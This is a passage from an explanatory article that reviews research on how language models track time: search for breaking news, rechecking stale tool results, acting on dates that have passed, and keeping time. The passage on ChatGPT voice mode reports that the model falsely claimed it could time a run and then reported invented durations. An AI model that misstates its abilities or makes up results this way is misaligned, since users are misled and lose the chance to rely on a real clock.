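| GPT-4.1 | off | 21.5 | 18.0 | 1.6 |
| GPT-4.1 | on | 17.7 | 24.3 | 17.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | off | 32.9 | 24.3 | 6.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | on | 15.2 | 9.9 | 7.8 |

Search helped GPT-4.1 most on the facts that change fastest, almost none of which it could answer correctly from training alone. DeepSeek-R1 gained almost nothing on those facts and lost more than half of its correct answers on the rest, because the search results led it to abandon what it had known. GPT-4.1 used ChatGPT's own search, while the researchers pasted Google results into DeepSeek-R1's prompt, and a model that can search again has a chance to recover from a bad first search.

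GPT-5, which came out after the benchmark, scored 63.8% on the same questions with search and 37.8% without. It scored 43.2% on the 111 hardest. These scores are a poor guide to accuracy on everyday questions, because the team deliberately chose questions that models get wrong. They show that a stronger model benefits from search even when the search results are poor, but that search doesn't solve the problem.

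Good sources help a great deal. The Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *AI Chatbots Struggle at Fact-Checking, but Curated Evidence Can Help* describes a fact-checking experiment in which web search gave disappointing results. The researchers then gave models summaries of relevant articles from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, and the best setup's score rose from 0.27 to 0.90, where 1 is perfect. Giving a model a professional fact-check is nearly giving it the answer, but the result fits the BBC's finding that models can usually use the right page once they have it.

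### When the page contradicts the model

A model that finds the right page can still reject it, as Gemini did when it mistook current news for satire. In the BBC test, 8.2% of errors occurred because the model overrode what it had found with its own reasoning or earlier beliefs. These 123 cases made up about 1% of the 12,600 answers. Gemini 3 Pro was the most prone to this kind of error, which accounted for 21% of its mistakes, but it still had the third-best score overall.

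The rate is probably higher than 1% for big surprises. Most of the BBC questions were about details for which training would not have given a model a firm answer, such as the city that would host the next round of peace talks. By contrast, Maduro had been president of Venezuela since 2013, so the training data of a model trained on text up to 2024 would have included many thousands of statements that he was president.

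In Pathirage and Srijomkwan's study of search decisions, Claude 3.5 Haiku may have rejected search results because of a date. It often appeared to search and then chose "not enough information", and in 31 of 79 such cases its stated reason mentioned a "future" or "fictional" date. But they suspect that their software failed to pass the search results to the model, in which case it had nothing to reject.

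Models can also be too ready to accept false details in a user's question. Suzgun and colleagues wrote questions about real news stories with one detail changed. One article described the group of nine people who had died in an avalanche, and the altered question asked who the six survivors were. Four models that had scored between 88% and 96% on ordinary questions scored between 19% and 70% on these. GPT-5 did worst, accepting the false detail 64% of the time. Detecting the error didn't always lead to a correct answer. Claude 4.5 Sonnet caught 78% of the false details but gave only 46% correct answers, while Grok 4 caught 59% and got 70% right, because its searches often turned up the true facts anyway.

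Someone who hasn't heard that a museum closed for good last month might ask when it opens on Sunday. A model that replies with opening hours has accepted a false premise. On the morning of Maduro's capture, ChatGPT made the opposite mistake and rejected a true premise. Telling a model to trust its users more would help with the second mistake but make the first more likely. The model needs to check the question's premise as well as look for the answer.

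Even after a successful search, the model has to keep using what it found. The result enters the context window alongside what the model wrote earlier, which may include a confident denial of what the search found. If the software later drops or summarises the page, the model has only its own account of it and may answer the next question from training instead of searching again. The page can also go out of date during a long conversation. There is little good evidence on how often models lose retrieved facts. One blogger's account, Howling Infinite's *Arguing with a gaslighting chatbot*, describes a long exchange in which ChatGPT eventually accepted that Sanae Takaichi had risen to power in Japan, but would not accept that Maduro had fallen.

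## Does a model know when earlier information needs checking again?

A search result stays in the context window after it goes out of date. A train delay that a model looked up at 9:00 may have changed by 9:05, while an airline's baggage allowance will probably stay the same for months. Each time the user comes back, a model with tools has to either answer from the earlier result or check again. Checking too rarely gives the user outdated answers, but checking every time makes the user wait for information that was already in the conversation.

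Cheng, Moakhar and colleagues at the University of Maryland built TicToc, a test of this choice. The first version had 34 scenarios and appeared in *Temporal Blindness in Multi-Turn LLM Agents* (2025). They later expanded it to 76 in *Your LLM Agents are Temporally Blind* (2026).

### How TicToc works

TicToc has 1,864 conversations. In each one, the assistant has already called a tool, for instance to look up hotel rooms, and the user then asks something the earlier result could answer, such as which of two hotels is cheaper or whether a booking went through. GPT-4o wrote the conversations from hand-written examples. GPT-4.1 and then the researchers removed faulty ones, including any whose last question hinted at the answer with words like "try again now".

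Each conversation has three versions, which differ only in how long the user waits before the last question. The average wait depends on how fast that kind of information changes:

| Speed of change | Example | Short gap | Medium gap | Long gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Airline baggage policy | 3 minutes | 3 days | 3 months |
| Moderate | Hotel rooms and rates | 3 minutes | 3 hours | 3 days |
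| Fast | Live auction price | 3 seconds | 3 minutes | 3 hours |

Students and paid crowd workers then judged whether the assistant should call the tool again or answer from what it had. With three versions of each conversation, there were 5,592 cases, and the researchers kept the 3,016 where people had a clear preference. In the others, nearly half of the total, people were divided or unsure, so it would be unfair to mark a model wrong for either choice.

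The paper is inconsistent about the scale for these judgments. The survey had four options, from a firm "answer directly" to a firm "call a tool". In the appendix, 0 means answering directly and 3 means calling the tool, but the main text seems to reverse this. As a result, it's unclear whether people wanted a new check in 1,904 of the cases and none in 1,112, or the other way round. The appendix is probably right, because later training with its version of the scale made models agree with people more.

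The score doesn't depend on which group is larger, because it gives both the same weight:

$$\text{score} = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{\% correct on "check again" cases} + \text{\% correct on "do not check" cases}).$$

A model that gets 80% of the "check again" cases right and 40% of the "do not check" cases right scores 60%, the average of the two. A model that always calls the tool scores 50%, because it gets all of the "check again" cases right and none of the others. A model that never calls the tool or flips a coin also scores 50%.

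### Timestamps made models check more, mostly at the wrong times too

Without timestamps, the best of the 18 models scored barely above 55%. That is about what one would expect, since a model with no information about how much time has passed can rely only on the topic. For example, an auction price probably needs checking more often than a fact about a planet.

The researchers then put the date and time on every message. OpenAI's models and some of the larger Qwen3 models improved, but none scored above 65%. Most models called tools more often both where people wanted a check and where they didn't, so the timestamps seem to have largely increased checking in general. That hardly raises the score. For example, if a model's rate of tool calls rises from 40% to 60% where people wanted a check, and from 30% to 50% where they didn't, its accuracy rises from 40% to 60% in the first group but falls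 from 70% to 50% in the second. Its score, the average of the two, stays at 55%.

To test whether the models were struggling to subtract one timestamp from another, Cheng and colleagues wrote the elapsed time into the message, as in "2 minutes passed". Most models did no better, and the few that improved gained at most four percentage points, so the arithmetic wasn't the main obstacle. The models failed to connect the elapsed time with how fast the information changes, and they did about equally badly on subjects that change slowly and those that change quickly.

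The number of messages had a clearer effect than the elapsed time. Models called tools more often in conversations of 13 or more turns than in short ones, with or without timestamps, and their scores dipped. This also held when the researchers compared conversations with similar time gaps, whether around three minutes or around three days. They suggest that models use the number of turns as a rough sign of how old the information is. That would be a poor measure of time, since a user can send ten messages in two minutes or one message after a fortnight. Another possible explanation is that longer conversations may contain more earlier tool calls, and models could be continuing the pattern.

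The reasoning traces of six Qwen3 models, from 0.6 to 32 billion parameters, suggest that the models rarely reasoned about time. A timestamp appeared in 1% to 3% of the traces, and any word about time, such as "hour" or "date", appeared in 9% to 16%. A trace is an incomplete record of what a model computes, so the time may have influenced a response even when the trace didn't mention it. But turning reasoning on barely raised the scores.

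In a quarter of all cases, the 1.7-billion-parameter model concluded in its trace that it could answer directly, then called the tool anyway. These cases made up 61% of its unnecessary calls. In models of eight billion parameters or more, this happened in about 2% of cases. Larger and newer models can still fail to act on their own reasoning. *Can Agents Keep Up with Time?* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that noted in their reasoning that an appointment had passed, then told the user to prepare for it.

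### Reminders, examples and training

The easiest remedy is an instruction in the system prompt. The Maryland team used one to remind models that things might change and that they should consider how much time had passed, but it made almost no difference.

A longer prompt with worked examples substantially improved the results of OpenAI's reasoning models o3 and o4-mini, but hardly changed those of most other models. The examples included a student waiting for exam results and a sensor in a houseplant's soil. If the soil was wet five minutes ago, it is still wet and there is no need to measure again, but after four days it has certainly lost water.

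This comparison also shows that a lack of instructions wasn't the whole problem for most models in TicToc. The people who set the standard had instructions, with examples, to weigh the elapsed time against the speed of change, and a badge on the screen showed them how much time had passed. In the main test, the models had only the timestamps. The prompt with examples gave the models much the same help as the people had.

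Training worked much better. The researchers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to the same conversation, one that people preferred and one that they didn't. Here one reply calls the tool and the other answers directly. For each pair, training tries to make the following loss small:

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,r(y_w) - r(y_l)\,] - \delta\big), \qquad r(y) = \log \frac{p_{\text{new}}(y)}{p_{\text{old}}(y)}$$

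Here $y_w$ is the preferred reply and $y_l$ is the other one. $p_{\text{new}}$ is the probability that the model in training gives to a reply, and $p_{\text{old}}$ is the probability from a frozen copy of the original model, so $r$ measures how much more likely training has made that reply. The function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how much weight a change from the original model gets. The loss falls as $r$ for the preferred reply rises relative to $r$ for the other reply.

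The last term, $\delta$, is the team's addition to the standard method. It is the distance between the average human judgment and the middle of the scale, 1.5. If everyone firmly chooses "call a tool", the average is 3 and $\delta$ is 1.5, so the model has to separate the two replies by a wide margin. If the average is 1.6, $\delta$ is only 0.1.

The team trained five open models on 50 of the scenarios and tested them on the other 26. The models had three to eight billion parameters, as the team lacked the computing power to train larger ones. All five made large gains. They couldn't have memorised the answers, because they had never seen the test scenarios, but they may have learned a rule based only on the length of the gap instead of good judgment. Such a rule would get many cases right, because in TicToc a gap of three seconds always belongs to the shortest group and a gap of three months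 always to the longest. Gaps of three minutes and three days are harder, because the right choice depends on the subject.

### When the information comes with an expiry time

In TicToc, the model has to judge how long a hotel price stays valid. Other software sets an explicit limit, such as an hour for a stored copy or thirty minutes for a login. The model then only has to compare the time elapsed with that limit.

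In *ChronoState*, Siavoshian, Ramadan and colleagues (2026) used questions like these to test whether software can give a model the elapsed time without writing it in the text. They avoid a written timestamp partly for security, because a user can contradict it, and partly because it can get lost in a long context. Their system converts the elapsed seconds into 31 numbers. Small trained components use those numbers to scale and shift the activity inside a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, whose weights stay fixed. The model then chooses among four actions, such as reusing the stored copy or fetching a new one.

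| How the model gets the elapsed time | Correct |
|---|---|
| No time given, untrained model | 37.3% |
| Written in the prompt, untrained model | 37.4% |
| Written in the prompt, after training | 98.9% |
| Hidden signal, after training | 93.1% |
| Hidden signal set to zero | 55.1% |
| Hidden signal borrowed from another question | 33.2% |

Showing the untrained model the elapsed time did not help, even though the prompt stated the limit. After training on written times, the model was almost always right and did better than the model with the hidden signal. This fits the TicToc result that a small model can learn to use a timestamp but doesn't do so by default.

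The hidden signal affects the choice. When the researchers swapped in the time from another question, the model usually picked the action that suited the swapped-in time. The model therefore needs a reliable source for the time, since a faulty clock would lead it to the wrong action. The skill was also narrow. Accuracy was 51% on questions about when a usage quota resets, which training had included only in combination with other limits. For simple expiry checks, the researchers recommend ordinary code, which can compare two times without making this kind of mistake.

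Agents (models that carry out tasks by calling one tool after another) often handle information that expires. For example, a cloud service may return a download link that works for only a few minutes, and only if the agent copies it exactly. *ContractBench* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 38 models on 33 tasks with such links, login tokens and request limits, using a simulated clock. Claude Opus 4.6 completed the most runs, at 77.8%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 74.8%. GPT-4o completed 23.2%.

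These scores don't measure awareness of time alone, because 24 of the tasks require the agent both to act in time and to leave the text unaltered. GPT-5.1 scored 48.5%, compared with GPT-5's 70.7%, mostly because it altered text. A more informative task tests whether the agent waits when it reaches a service's request limit. GPT-4o succeeded in 80% of its runs on that task and GPT-5 in none. The researchers attribute such reversals to capable models retrying too aggressively when they should wait.

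GPT-5.1 also retried 42 failed runs. It succeeded in six without a hint, eight with a correct description of its error and five with a wrong description. Those differences are small, and the improvement came from runs with errors such as altered text. Feedback about timing didn't help, perhaps because telling a model that it waited too long doesn't specify what it should do next.

### Do newer models check at the right time?

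The models in TicToc date from 2024 and 2025. Some tests of 2026 models study the same choice of whether to check again, but do so differently, by changing information after the model has read it.

In *When Agent Context Goes Stale*, Liu, Fang and Qian (2026) had agents answer questions from a folder of documents. As soon as an agent had read a certain fact, the software changed it in the file, leaving the old version in the agent's context. The researchers tested three models on 40 questions, and all three answered every question correctly when nothing changed.

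| Model | No notice of the change | Alert that the file had changed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 20 of 40 | 26 of 40 |
| GLM 5.2 | 15 of 40 | 23 of 40 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 of 40 | 31 of 40 |

The results without a notice are little evidence about a model's judgment, because the file changed at once and nothing alerted the model. A person might not have reopened it either. With an alert, a model had good reason to reread the file but often didn't. GLM 5.2 was right in 17 of the 18 cases where it reread a file after an alert, and in 6 of the 22 where it didn't. In 14 of those 22, though, the alert came only as the model was about to answer.

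The researchers' own software watches the files and repairs or removes outdated text in the context, so the model doesn't have to decide whether to check them again. With it, all three models scored 40 out of 40. But the software can't correct a plan or summary that the model has already based on the old text, and the test covered only local files.

An operator could instead force the agent to check again every time. *When Harnesses Lose the Signal* (2026) reports that forced checks raised the success rate by about 13 percentage points when observations were two steps out of date, but lowered it by about 9 points when they were fresh. Most of the gain remained even when the software made the check but hid the result from the agent, so new information can't fully explain the improvement.

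An agent with hundreds of notes from earlier work can't check them all. In *When Stale Constraints Go Unchecked*, Nakayashiki (2026) gave models six notes about a business and let them look up the sources of two before making a decision. According to one note, a targeted discount had backfired and must not be used again. A later record had withdrawn that ban, and a model would see this if it looked up the note's source. The six models in the main test included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

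The models looked up the source of the ban in only about a fifth of runs, so about three in four decisions followed the outdated note. When the note left out the bad result and the ban, they looked up the source in about two thirds of runs. The models seem to treat a firm ban as settled and not worth checking. They had no trouble using the correction once they found it. In the main run, all 32 decisions by models that had chosen to look up the source agreed with the current record, compared with 2 of the 118 by models that hadn't.

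Adding one sentence that told the models to prioritize notes stating a limit or prohibition on one of the options made their decisions agree with the current record more often. In a version with three such notes, agreement rose from 16 out of 150 decisions to all 150. Showing the date of the latest record next to every note made no measurable difference, and neither did telling the models to check the oldest notes first.

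That rule suits this scenario unusually well because the outdated note happened to be a ban on the most tempting option. It might not help an agent whose old notes are mostly addresses and prices. Allowing more checks also helped. When the models could look up four of the six sources, they checked the outdated ban in 89% of runs without any special instruction.

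## Does a model that knows the date act on it?

The record of a booking doesn't change when its date passes, so there may be nothing to look up again. A user may need help preparing for an appointment on 6 May, but preparation is pointless after that day, even if nobody has written a new message or changed a note. A model can tell that the appointment has passed only by comparing its date with today's.

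Su and colleagues tested whether models make that comparison and use it. In their main example, a user talks to an assistant on 1 March about a medical check-up at 9:00 on 6 May. The assistant's notes include reminders to fast, bring the confirmation form and rest early. On 5 June the user returns to the same conversation and asks how to plan the evening.

If the user had asked on 5 May, advice about fasting would have been right. By 5 June, the check-up date has passed. The user may have had the check-up, missed it or moved it, and the conversation doesn't show which. A good reply leaves out advice on preparing for the check-up and suggests a quiet evening, or asks what the user wants to plan for.

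### A fixed history and a movable clock

The researchers collected 940 replies from five models, using up to 19 kinds of event, such as visa interviews and thesis defences. The earlier conversation and the notes stayed the same while a simulated clock moved from before the event to 30 or 120 days after it. The notes also contained an unrelated invitation and the user's old plan to rest tonight and carry on tomorrow, which a model could easily copy into its reply.

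The models got the time in one of five ways:

- They had a clock tool and no other source for the date.
- The user's question began with the current date and time.
- The conversation already contained a clock call and its result.
- A note gave today's date, the date of the event and whether that date had passed.
- The user asked for an answer as of a named date.

A separate test checked whether the models could handle dates at all, with 70 direct questions such as whether a given date was in the past. Four models got 69 or 70 right. The fifth, qwen3-vl-plus, got 57, and all 13 of its mistakes were on dates that had passed.

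### Correct reasoning, outdated advice

With only the clock tool, those four models called the clock in 105 of 112 runs after the event date. But in 42 of the 92 replies that the researchers could classify, the model still treated the appointment as upcoming. Models that hadn't called the clock made the same mistake in 31 of 32 replies, most of them from qwen3-vl-plus.

The four models also show their reasoning traces. The researchers pooled 346 replies in which one of these models had the current date, from the clock or the prompt, and searched the traces for statements that the event date had passed. They found such a statement in 342 traces, but in 116 of those cases the answer still advised the user to prepare. The four replies without such a statement also gave outdated answers.

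DeepSeek-V4-Flash, for example, checked the clock on 5 June and noted in its trace that 6 May was a month ago. It then told the user to write down the appointment time, check the clinic's location, sleep early and try again tomorrow. In 16 replies across the whole study, the answer itself said that the date had passed but still recommended preparing.

Because traces are incomplete, these cases can't show exactly where the process went wrong. They do rule out the simplest explanation, that the model never obtained the date or never connected it with the appointment. Models can also fail to act on what they know in tasks that don't involve dates. *The belief-action gap in language model agents* (Okcu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a model in a simple maze game that correctly reported that a wall blocked its way but still chose that direction.

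### Giving the model the date, or the conclusion

The table shows how many replies treated the event as upcoming after its date had passed. Each column is one way of supplying the time.

| Model | Clock tool only | Date in the question | Clock result already there | Note that the date has passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 21 of 25 | 11 of 25 | 27 of 38 | 0 of 37 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 22 of 26 | 17 of 27 | 21 of 38 | 0 of 38 |
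| hy3 | 5 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 0 of 21 | 0 of 26 | 0 of 37 | 0 of 38 |
| qwen3-vl-plus | 25 of 26 | 2 of 28 | 0 of 38 | 0 of 38 |

Some of these columns cover more events than others, so the fairest comparison uses matched pairs, in which the model, event and date are the same and only the source of the time differs. Putting the date in the question cut outdated replies from 71 to 28 in 118 pairs. More than half of that improvement came from qwen3-vl-plus, which had never checked the clock after the event date and only needed to be given the time. Inserting a clock result barely helped DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which had nearly always checked the clock by itself and whose outdated replies fell from 21 to 19 in 25 pairs.

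The note that the date had passed cut outdated replies from 73 to 0 in 123 pairs. The software had already compared 6 May with 5 June and written down the result, so the models only had to use it, which all five could do. This is evidence that having software compare the dates is a remedy, but it is little evidence of whether the models can keep track of dates themselves.

Most of the traces already contained the right conclusion, so the models weren't necessarily bad at comparing dates either. The wording of the request seems to matter too. When the user asked for an answer as of a named date 30 days after the event, none of the 69 replies treated the event as upcoming, even though the model wasn't given the result of the comparison. When the question only began with that date, 11 of 62 replies treated the event as upcoming. An instruction to answer as of today's date might therefore prevent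 many of these errors, and it would be easier to add than software to pick out the relevant date from a user's notes. The researchers didn't test such an instruction with the 120-day gap.

A longer absence might be expected to make the mistake more obvious, but it didn't. With a clock result already in the conversation, outdated replies rose from 18 of 93 after 30 days to 30 of 93 after 120 days. With only the clock tool, the two gaps gave almost the same result. (Su and colleagues suggest that models may read "tonight" and "tomorrow" in the old notes as referring to the day of the new question.)

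### Did the check-up take place?

A model that stops treating the check-up as upcoming can make a different mistake by assuming that it took place. Of the 189 replies written with the note that the date had passed, 102 (54%) used wording associated with the event having taken place. A reply congratulating the user on finishing the check-up would not help someone who had missed it and needed to book another.

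The 54% comes from a keyword search that includes hedged mentions, so it could count a reasonable reply saying that the check-up may be finished. The share of replies that assumed the user had attended is probably lower, but the study doesn't establish it.

The researchers also had another model judge whether the advice suited the situation. To pass, a reply had to avoid suggesting preparation for the past event and offer something suitable for the evening. Among replies that followed a clock call, the judge accepted 41 of the 47 that had stopped treating the event as upcoming, and none of the 41 that hadn't. A reply could apparently pass while wrongly assuming that the user had been to the check-up, so the number accepted may be too high.

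### Two versions of one model

DeepSeek-V4-Flash and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash received the same notes, question and clock tool. Both called the clock in almost every run, and their traces usually included a statement that the date had passed. When the clock tool was the only source of the current date, V4-Flash gave outdated advice in 84% of its replies and V4.1-Flash in none of 21. A sample of 21 is too small to rule out occasional errors, but V4.1-Flash also gave no outdated advice in the 63 replies where the question included the date or a clock result was already present.

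V4.1-Flash avoided the error without a note that did the comparison for it, which counts against calling the failure inherent to language models. According to DeepSeek (2026), V4.1-Flash has a new architecture, new methods of initial training and more reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful results. One or more of these changes could explain why it avoided the error, but the result doesn't show which.

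*LLMs are Greedy Agents* (Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues, 2025) provides some separate evidence that reinforcement learning can help a model act on its own reasoning. In the study, small Gemma 2 models chose repeatedly between buttons with unknown rewards. The models' reasoning was correct 87% of the time, but even then 64% of their choices went to the button that had given the best rewards so far. Reinforcement learning narrowed this gap between reasoning and choices. The task is very different from planning an evening, so the result makes the explanation plausible for V4.1-Flash but doesn't confirm it.

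The study of returning users has other limits. The researchers wrote all the conversations themselves, in Chinese, with one set of notes for each kind of event and nearly the same question throughout. Automated judges scored the replies. A second judge agreed with the first on 366 of 379 replies about whether the event was still upcoming, but two models can make the same mistake. When the researchers repeated 48 of the cases, the verdict changed at least once in 13 of them. The study included no model from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, and DeepSeek had retired V4-Flash by September 2026.

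### The same gap in other models

*Before You Continue* (2026) tests those companies' models differently, using conversations in which a user is about to break a time-dependent rule, or has just broken one, and asks about something else. In one, a patient is due to have a tooth removed under sedation at 11:30 and may drink clear fluids until two hours before. At 10:05, the patient asks whether to drink a bottle of water in big gulps or steady sips. Kimi K3 recommended steady sips, although the patient should have stopped drinking 35 minutes earlier.

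The researchers ran 33 such scenarios on 13 models in three ways: asking how much time had passed or was left, asking the user's ordinary question, and asking that question with the elapsed time stated in the system prompt. Every message had a timestamp. To count as catching the problem, a reply had to identify it and change the advice. The table gives percentages for six of the models and the average for all 13.

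| Model | Correct time when asked | Caught the problem | Caught it with the elapsed time stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 97 | 64 | 88 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 48 | 91 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 94 | 36 | 85 |
| Kimi K3 | 76 | 18 | 45 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 91 | 13 | 53 |
| All 13 models | 85 | 33 | 63 |

When asked directly, models gave the correct time in 364 cases, but in 226 of these (62%) the same model missed the problem when it got the ordinary question. This is weaker evidence of a failure to act than the reasoning traces in Su and colleagues' study, because a model that can work out the time when asked may not have done so when it wrote the advice.

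Stating the elapsed time fixed only 119 of those 226 misses, while the note about the check-up worked every time, probably because it left the model less to do. If the system prompt states that 50 hours have passed, the model has to recall the rule, compare it with the elapsed time and recognise that the user's question involves breaking it. With the note, the model only had to do the last of these.

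On a larger set of conversations, the models caught 30.5% of the violations. The researchers chose cases that would bring out differences between models, so this figure doesn't estimate how often models fail in everyday use. In matched cases, models caught 36.1% of violations when every message had a timestamp, and 18.6% when the system prompt gave the current time and the conversation gave the time of the earlier event. The models could work out the elapsed time either way. Many chat services supply only the date or time in the system prompt, so the second condition is closer to what users get.

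The models caught about 36% of violations involving medication, medical procedures or emergencies, the same share as for violations with a lesser risk of injury or illness. When a conversation had no timestamps and the model should have asked how much time had passed, it did so in only 3.7% of cases.

Claude Opus 5 also led on the larger set, scoring 84.9%, while no other model reached 50%. Part of its lead came from warning more readily. It gave false alarms in 7% of cases where the user was within the rules, compared with an average of about 2%. It also helped settle disagreements between the two models that judged the replies, including its own replies. A human reviewer agreed only moderately with the final verdicts on the larger set, at 0.53 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

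A model can seem to keep up with the user's situation when it is simply inclined to give reminders. *TriggerBench* (Zhang, Wang et al., 2026) tested this with situations such as a user who put a cello in a taxi's boot and later writes that they have arrived. With its reasoning set to high, GPT-5.2 gave the necessary reminder in 98% of ordinary cases. In other versions, an earlier message had already resolved the problem or made the user's next step acceptable, and GPT-5.2 correctly stayed silent in only 44% of them. GPT-4o gave the necessary reminder less often (63%) but was better at staying silent (83%). Unnecessary reminders give users reason to doubt that the model has followed the conversation.

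### TIMEBench

*TIME* (Das, 2026) introduced TIMEBench, a test of 77 short conversations in seven categories, each run ten times. In one, a user writes at 18:53 that they are about to see a Spider-Man film and want no spoilers. Six hours later, they return with a question about the characters. A model should recognise that the user has probably seen the film and can discuss it.

Qwen3-32B rarely recognised that a gap between messages might have changed the user's situation. It succeeded in 0.9% of runs without a reasoning trace and 3.6% with one. Das then trained it to reason in short bursts, at any point in a reply, when a timestamp or something in the conversation suggested a change. The last stage of training used only 128 handwritten conversations. Afterwards, the model succeeded in 58.2% of runs that tested these gaps, and its overall score rose from 37.4 to 64.8 out of 100.

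The training included long gaps, so part of the improvement may reflect practice on similar cases. But Das left anomalies, such as a jump of more than a century between messages, out of the training, and the model still improved from 3.6% to 44.5% at spotting them.

TIMEBench can't show whether a model acts on what it notices, because it gives credit for awareness in either the reasoning or the reply. For instance, a model that receives a message dated 30 February passes even if it mentions the impossible date only in its reasoning. DeepSeek-V4-Flash's answer about the check-up would probably have passed too, since the model noted in its reasoning that the appointment was a month ago. The improvement to 58.2% therefore shows that training can make a model much more likely to notice a gap, but the model may still have given the user outdated advice in some of the cases it passed.

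## Can a model keep time or act at a set moment?

In a video that spread widely in the spring of 2026, a TikTok user known as Husk told ChatGPT's voice mode that he was going to run a mile and asked it to time him. He said he was back about five seconds later (Business Report, 2026). ChatGPT gave his time as ten minutes and twelve seconds (The Mary Sue, *TikTok Fact-Checks ChatGPT About Its Timer Feature*).

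In April the interviewer Laurie Segall showed the video to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. Gizmodo's *Sam Altman Says It’ll Take Another Year* quotes him as saying this was "a known issue" and that it might be "another year before something like that works well". Husk played the interview to ChatGPT, which answered that some voice models might not have the ability, "but I do". It then timed another run. Husk ended the run almost at once, but ChatGPT reported a time of 7 minutes and 42 seconds.

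Both figures are ordinary times for a mile, which suggests that the model, having no measurement, gave the kind of number that usually answers the question. Its claim to have a timer was a separate mistake, and probably the more harmful one, since a user who is told "I can't time you" will use a phone instead.

### Why the model can't measure a silence

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026) describes two older designs for voice mode. The first chained three models together, one to transcribe the user's speech, one to write a reply and one to read it aloud. In the second, a single model handled the sound directly, but it still worked in turns and waited for the user to stop speaking. With either design, a timed run goes roughly like this:

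1. Husk asks ChatGPT to time him. The software detects that he has stopped talking and starts the model.
2. The model produces a reply, such as "Go!", and stops computing.
3. Husk runs, or stands still for five seconds. The model does nothing.
4. Husk says he is back, and the software starts the model again with the conversation so far.
5. The model has to give a duration, but the conversation contains neither a start time nor a finish time.

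Unless the software adds timestamps, any duration the model gives is a guess. A more capable model would do better only by labeling the duration as a guess or by using a clock.

Wang and colleagues, who proposed the equation relating tokens to clock time, tested whether models can at least use the length of a text to judge how long it took to write. They collected 300 pairs of chatbot replies of very different lengths and asked six models which reply in each pair had taken longer to generate. In some versions they added the number of tokens or a log of start and finish times. In some of the logs, the longer reply had taken less time, and the correct answer was the one the log supported. The table shows the percentage of correct answers from three of the models. Guessing would give 50%.

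| Information given | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.3-70B | QwQ-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The replies only | 66.8 | 91.3 | 91.5 |
| Token counts | 92.7 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Times that fit the lengths | 80.9 | 93.5 | 99.3 |
| Times that contradict the lengths | 26.8 | 74.0 | 99.2 |
| Contradictory times and token counts | 12.9 | 40.1 | 99.1 |

The models in this test compared the lengths of two finished texts. They didn't have to estimate a number of seconds or judge how long they had been writing. The test therefore doesn't establish Wang and colleagues' conclusion that language models can perceive the passage of time.

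The last two rows matter more for practical use. Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.3-70B often relied on length even when they had a written record of the times, and adding the token counts made this worse. QwQ-32B, which reasons before it answers, almost always followed the record. If software logs when a run starts and ends, a model like QwQ-32B can probably read the log correctly.

In a second experiment, the researchers told models that the user was in a hurry, and the models wrote shorter answers without losing accuracy. That is helpful, but it requires only the knowledge that short answers are quicker, not a sense of how much time has passed.

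Voice models also have trouble controlling how long they speak. *TiCo* (2026) introduced a test with requests for replies of a set length, such as about 15 seconds, and existing models frequently missed the target. The researchers then trained a model to insert markers into its output showing how many seconds it had been speaking, which cut the duration error by a factor of 2.7 compared with the original model. But these markers can't track time while the model is silent, as it was when Husk was running.

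### Remembering to do something later

Timing a run means measuring an interval that has ended, but a user may also ask for something in the future, such as a reminder at nine o'clock. Psychologists call the ability to carry out an intention at the right time prospective memory. It takes more than remembering the intention. If a user asks an assistant to share some slides once the boss has approved them, a discussion of revisions may remind the assistant of the request, but the assistant should still wait for the approval and then share the slides only once.

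*PM-Bench* (Liu and Gabriel, 2026) adapts a psychological test called Virtual Week, in which people must remember to do errands as they go through a simulated week. This version has 80 steps over seven days. At each step, the model reads a short scene, such as making breakfast, and chooses one of three ways to continue. It also gets a menu of actions, including decoys, and must select any that are due. Some actions depend on the time ("Take asthma medication at 21:00") and others on an event, such as an appointment slot opening up. The model sees the clock, the email inbox and nine other sources of information only if it asks for them.

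There are 81 scored tasks. The score, called F1, penalises both missed tasks and actions at the wrong moment:

$$F_1 = \frac{2TP}{2TP + FP + FN}$$

$TP$ is the number of due actions that the model selected, $FP$ the number it selected when they weren't due, and $FN$ the number of due actions it missed. For example, a model that does 60 of the 81 tasks on time and takes 20 wrong actions scores 120/161, or about 75%. A model that selected every action at every step would catch all the due tasks but score low because of its many wrong actions.

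Liu and Gabriel tested eight models with several kinds of help. A reminder here tells the model to consider checking the hidden sources. The last two columns give totals for all eight models.

| Help given | Average score | Wrong actions | Checks of hidden sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60.0% | 199 | 106 |
| A running to-do list | 62.8% | 134 | 118 |
| Reminders the model can switch on | 65.1% | 178 | 130 |
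| A reminder every hour | 56.6% | 422 | 172 |
| A reminder every half hour | 57.8% | 489 | 203 |
| Three helper models and a coordinator | 45.2% | 273 | 1,661 |

Without help, the models made about one check for every six steps. Prompting them to check more often led to more wrong actions and a lower average score. Reminders that the models could switch on gave the best average score, but even then the models completed 54.7% of the tasks that required checking the clock and only 10.0% of those that depended on another hidden source. The helper models checked far more often, but the coordinator was poor at turning their findings into the right actions.

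GPT-5.4 got the highest single score, 79.1%, with optional reminders. (The paper's abstract gives 65.1% as the best result, but the tables show that this is the average of all eight models.) GPT-5.3-Codex scored 78.9% with no help. Each combination ran once, on the same simulated week, so small differences may be due to chance.

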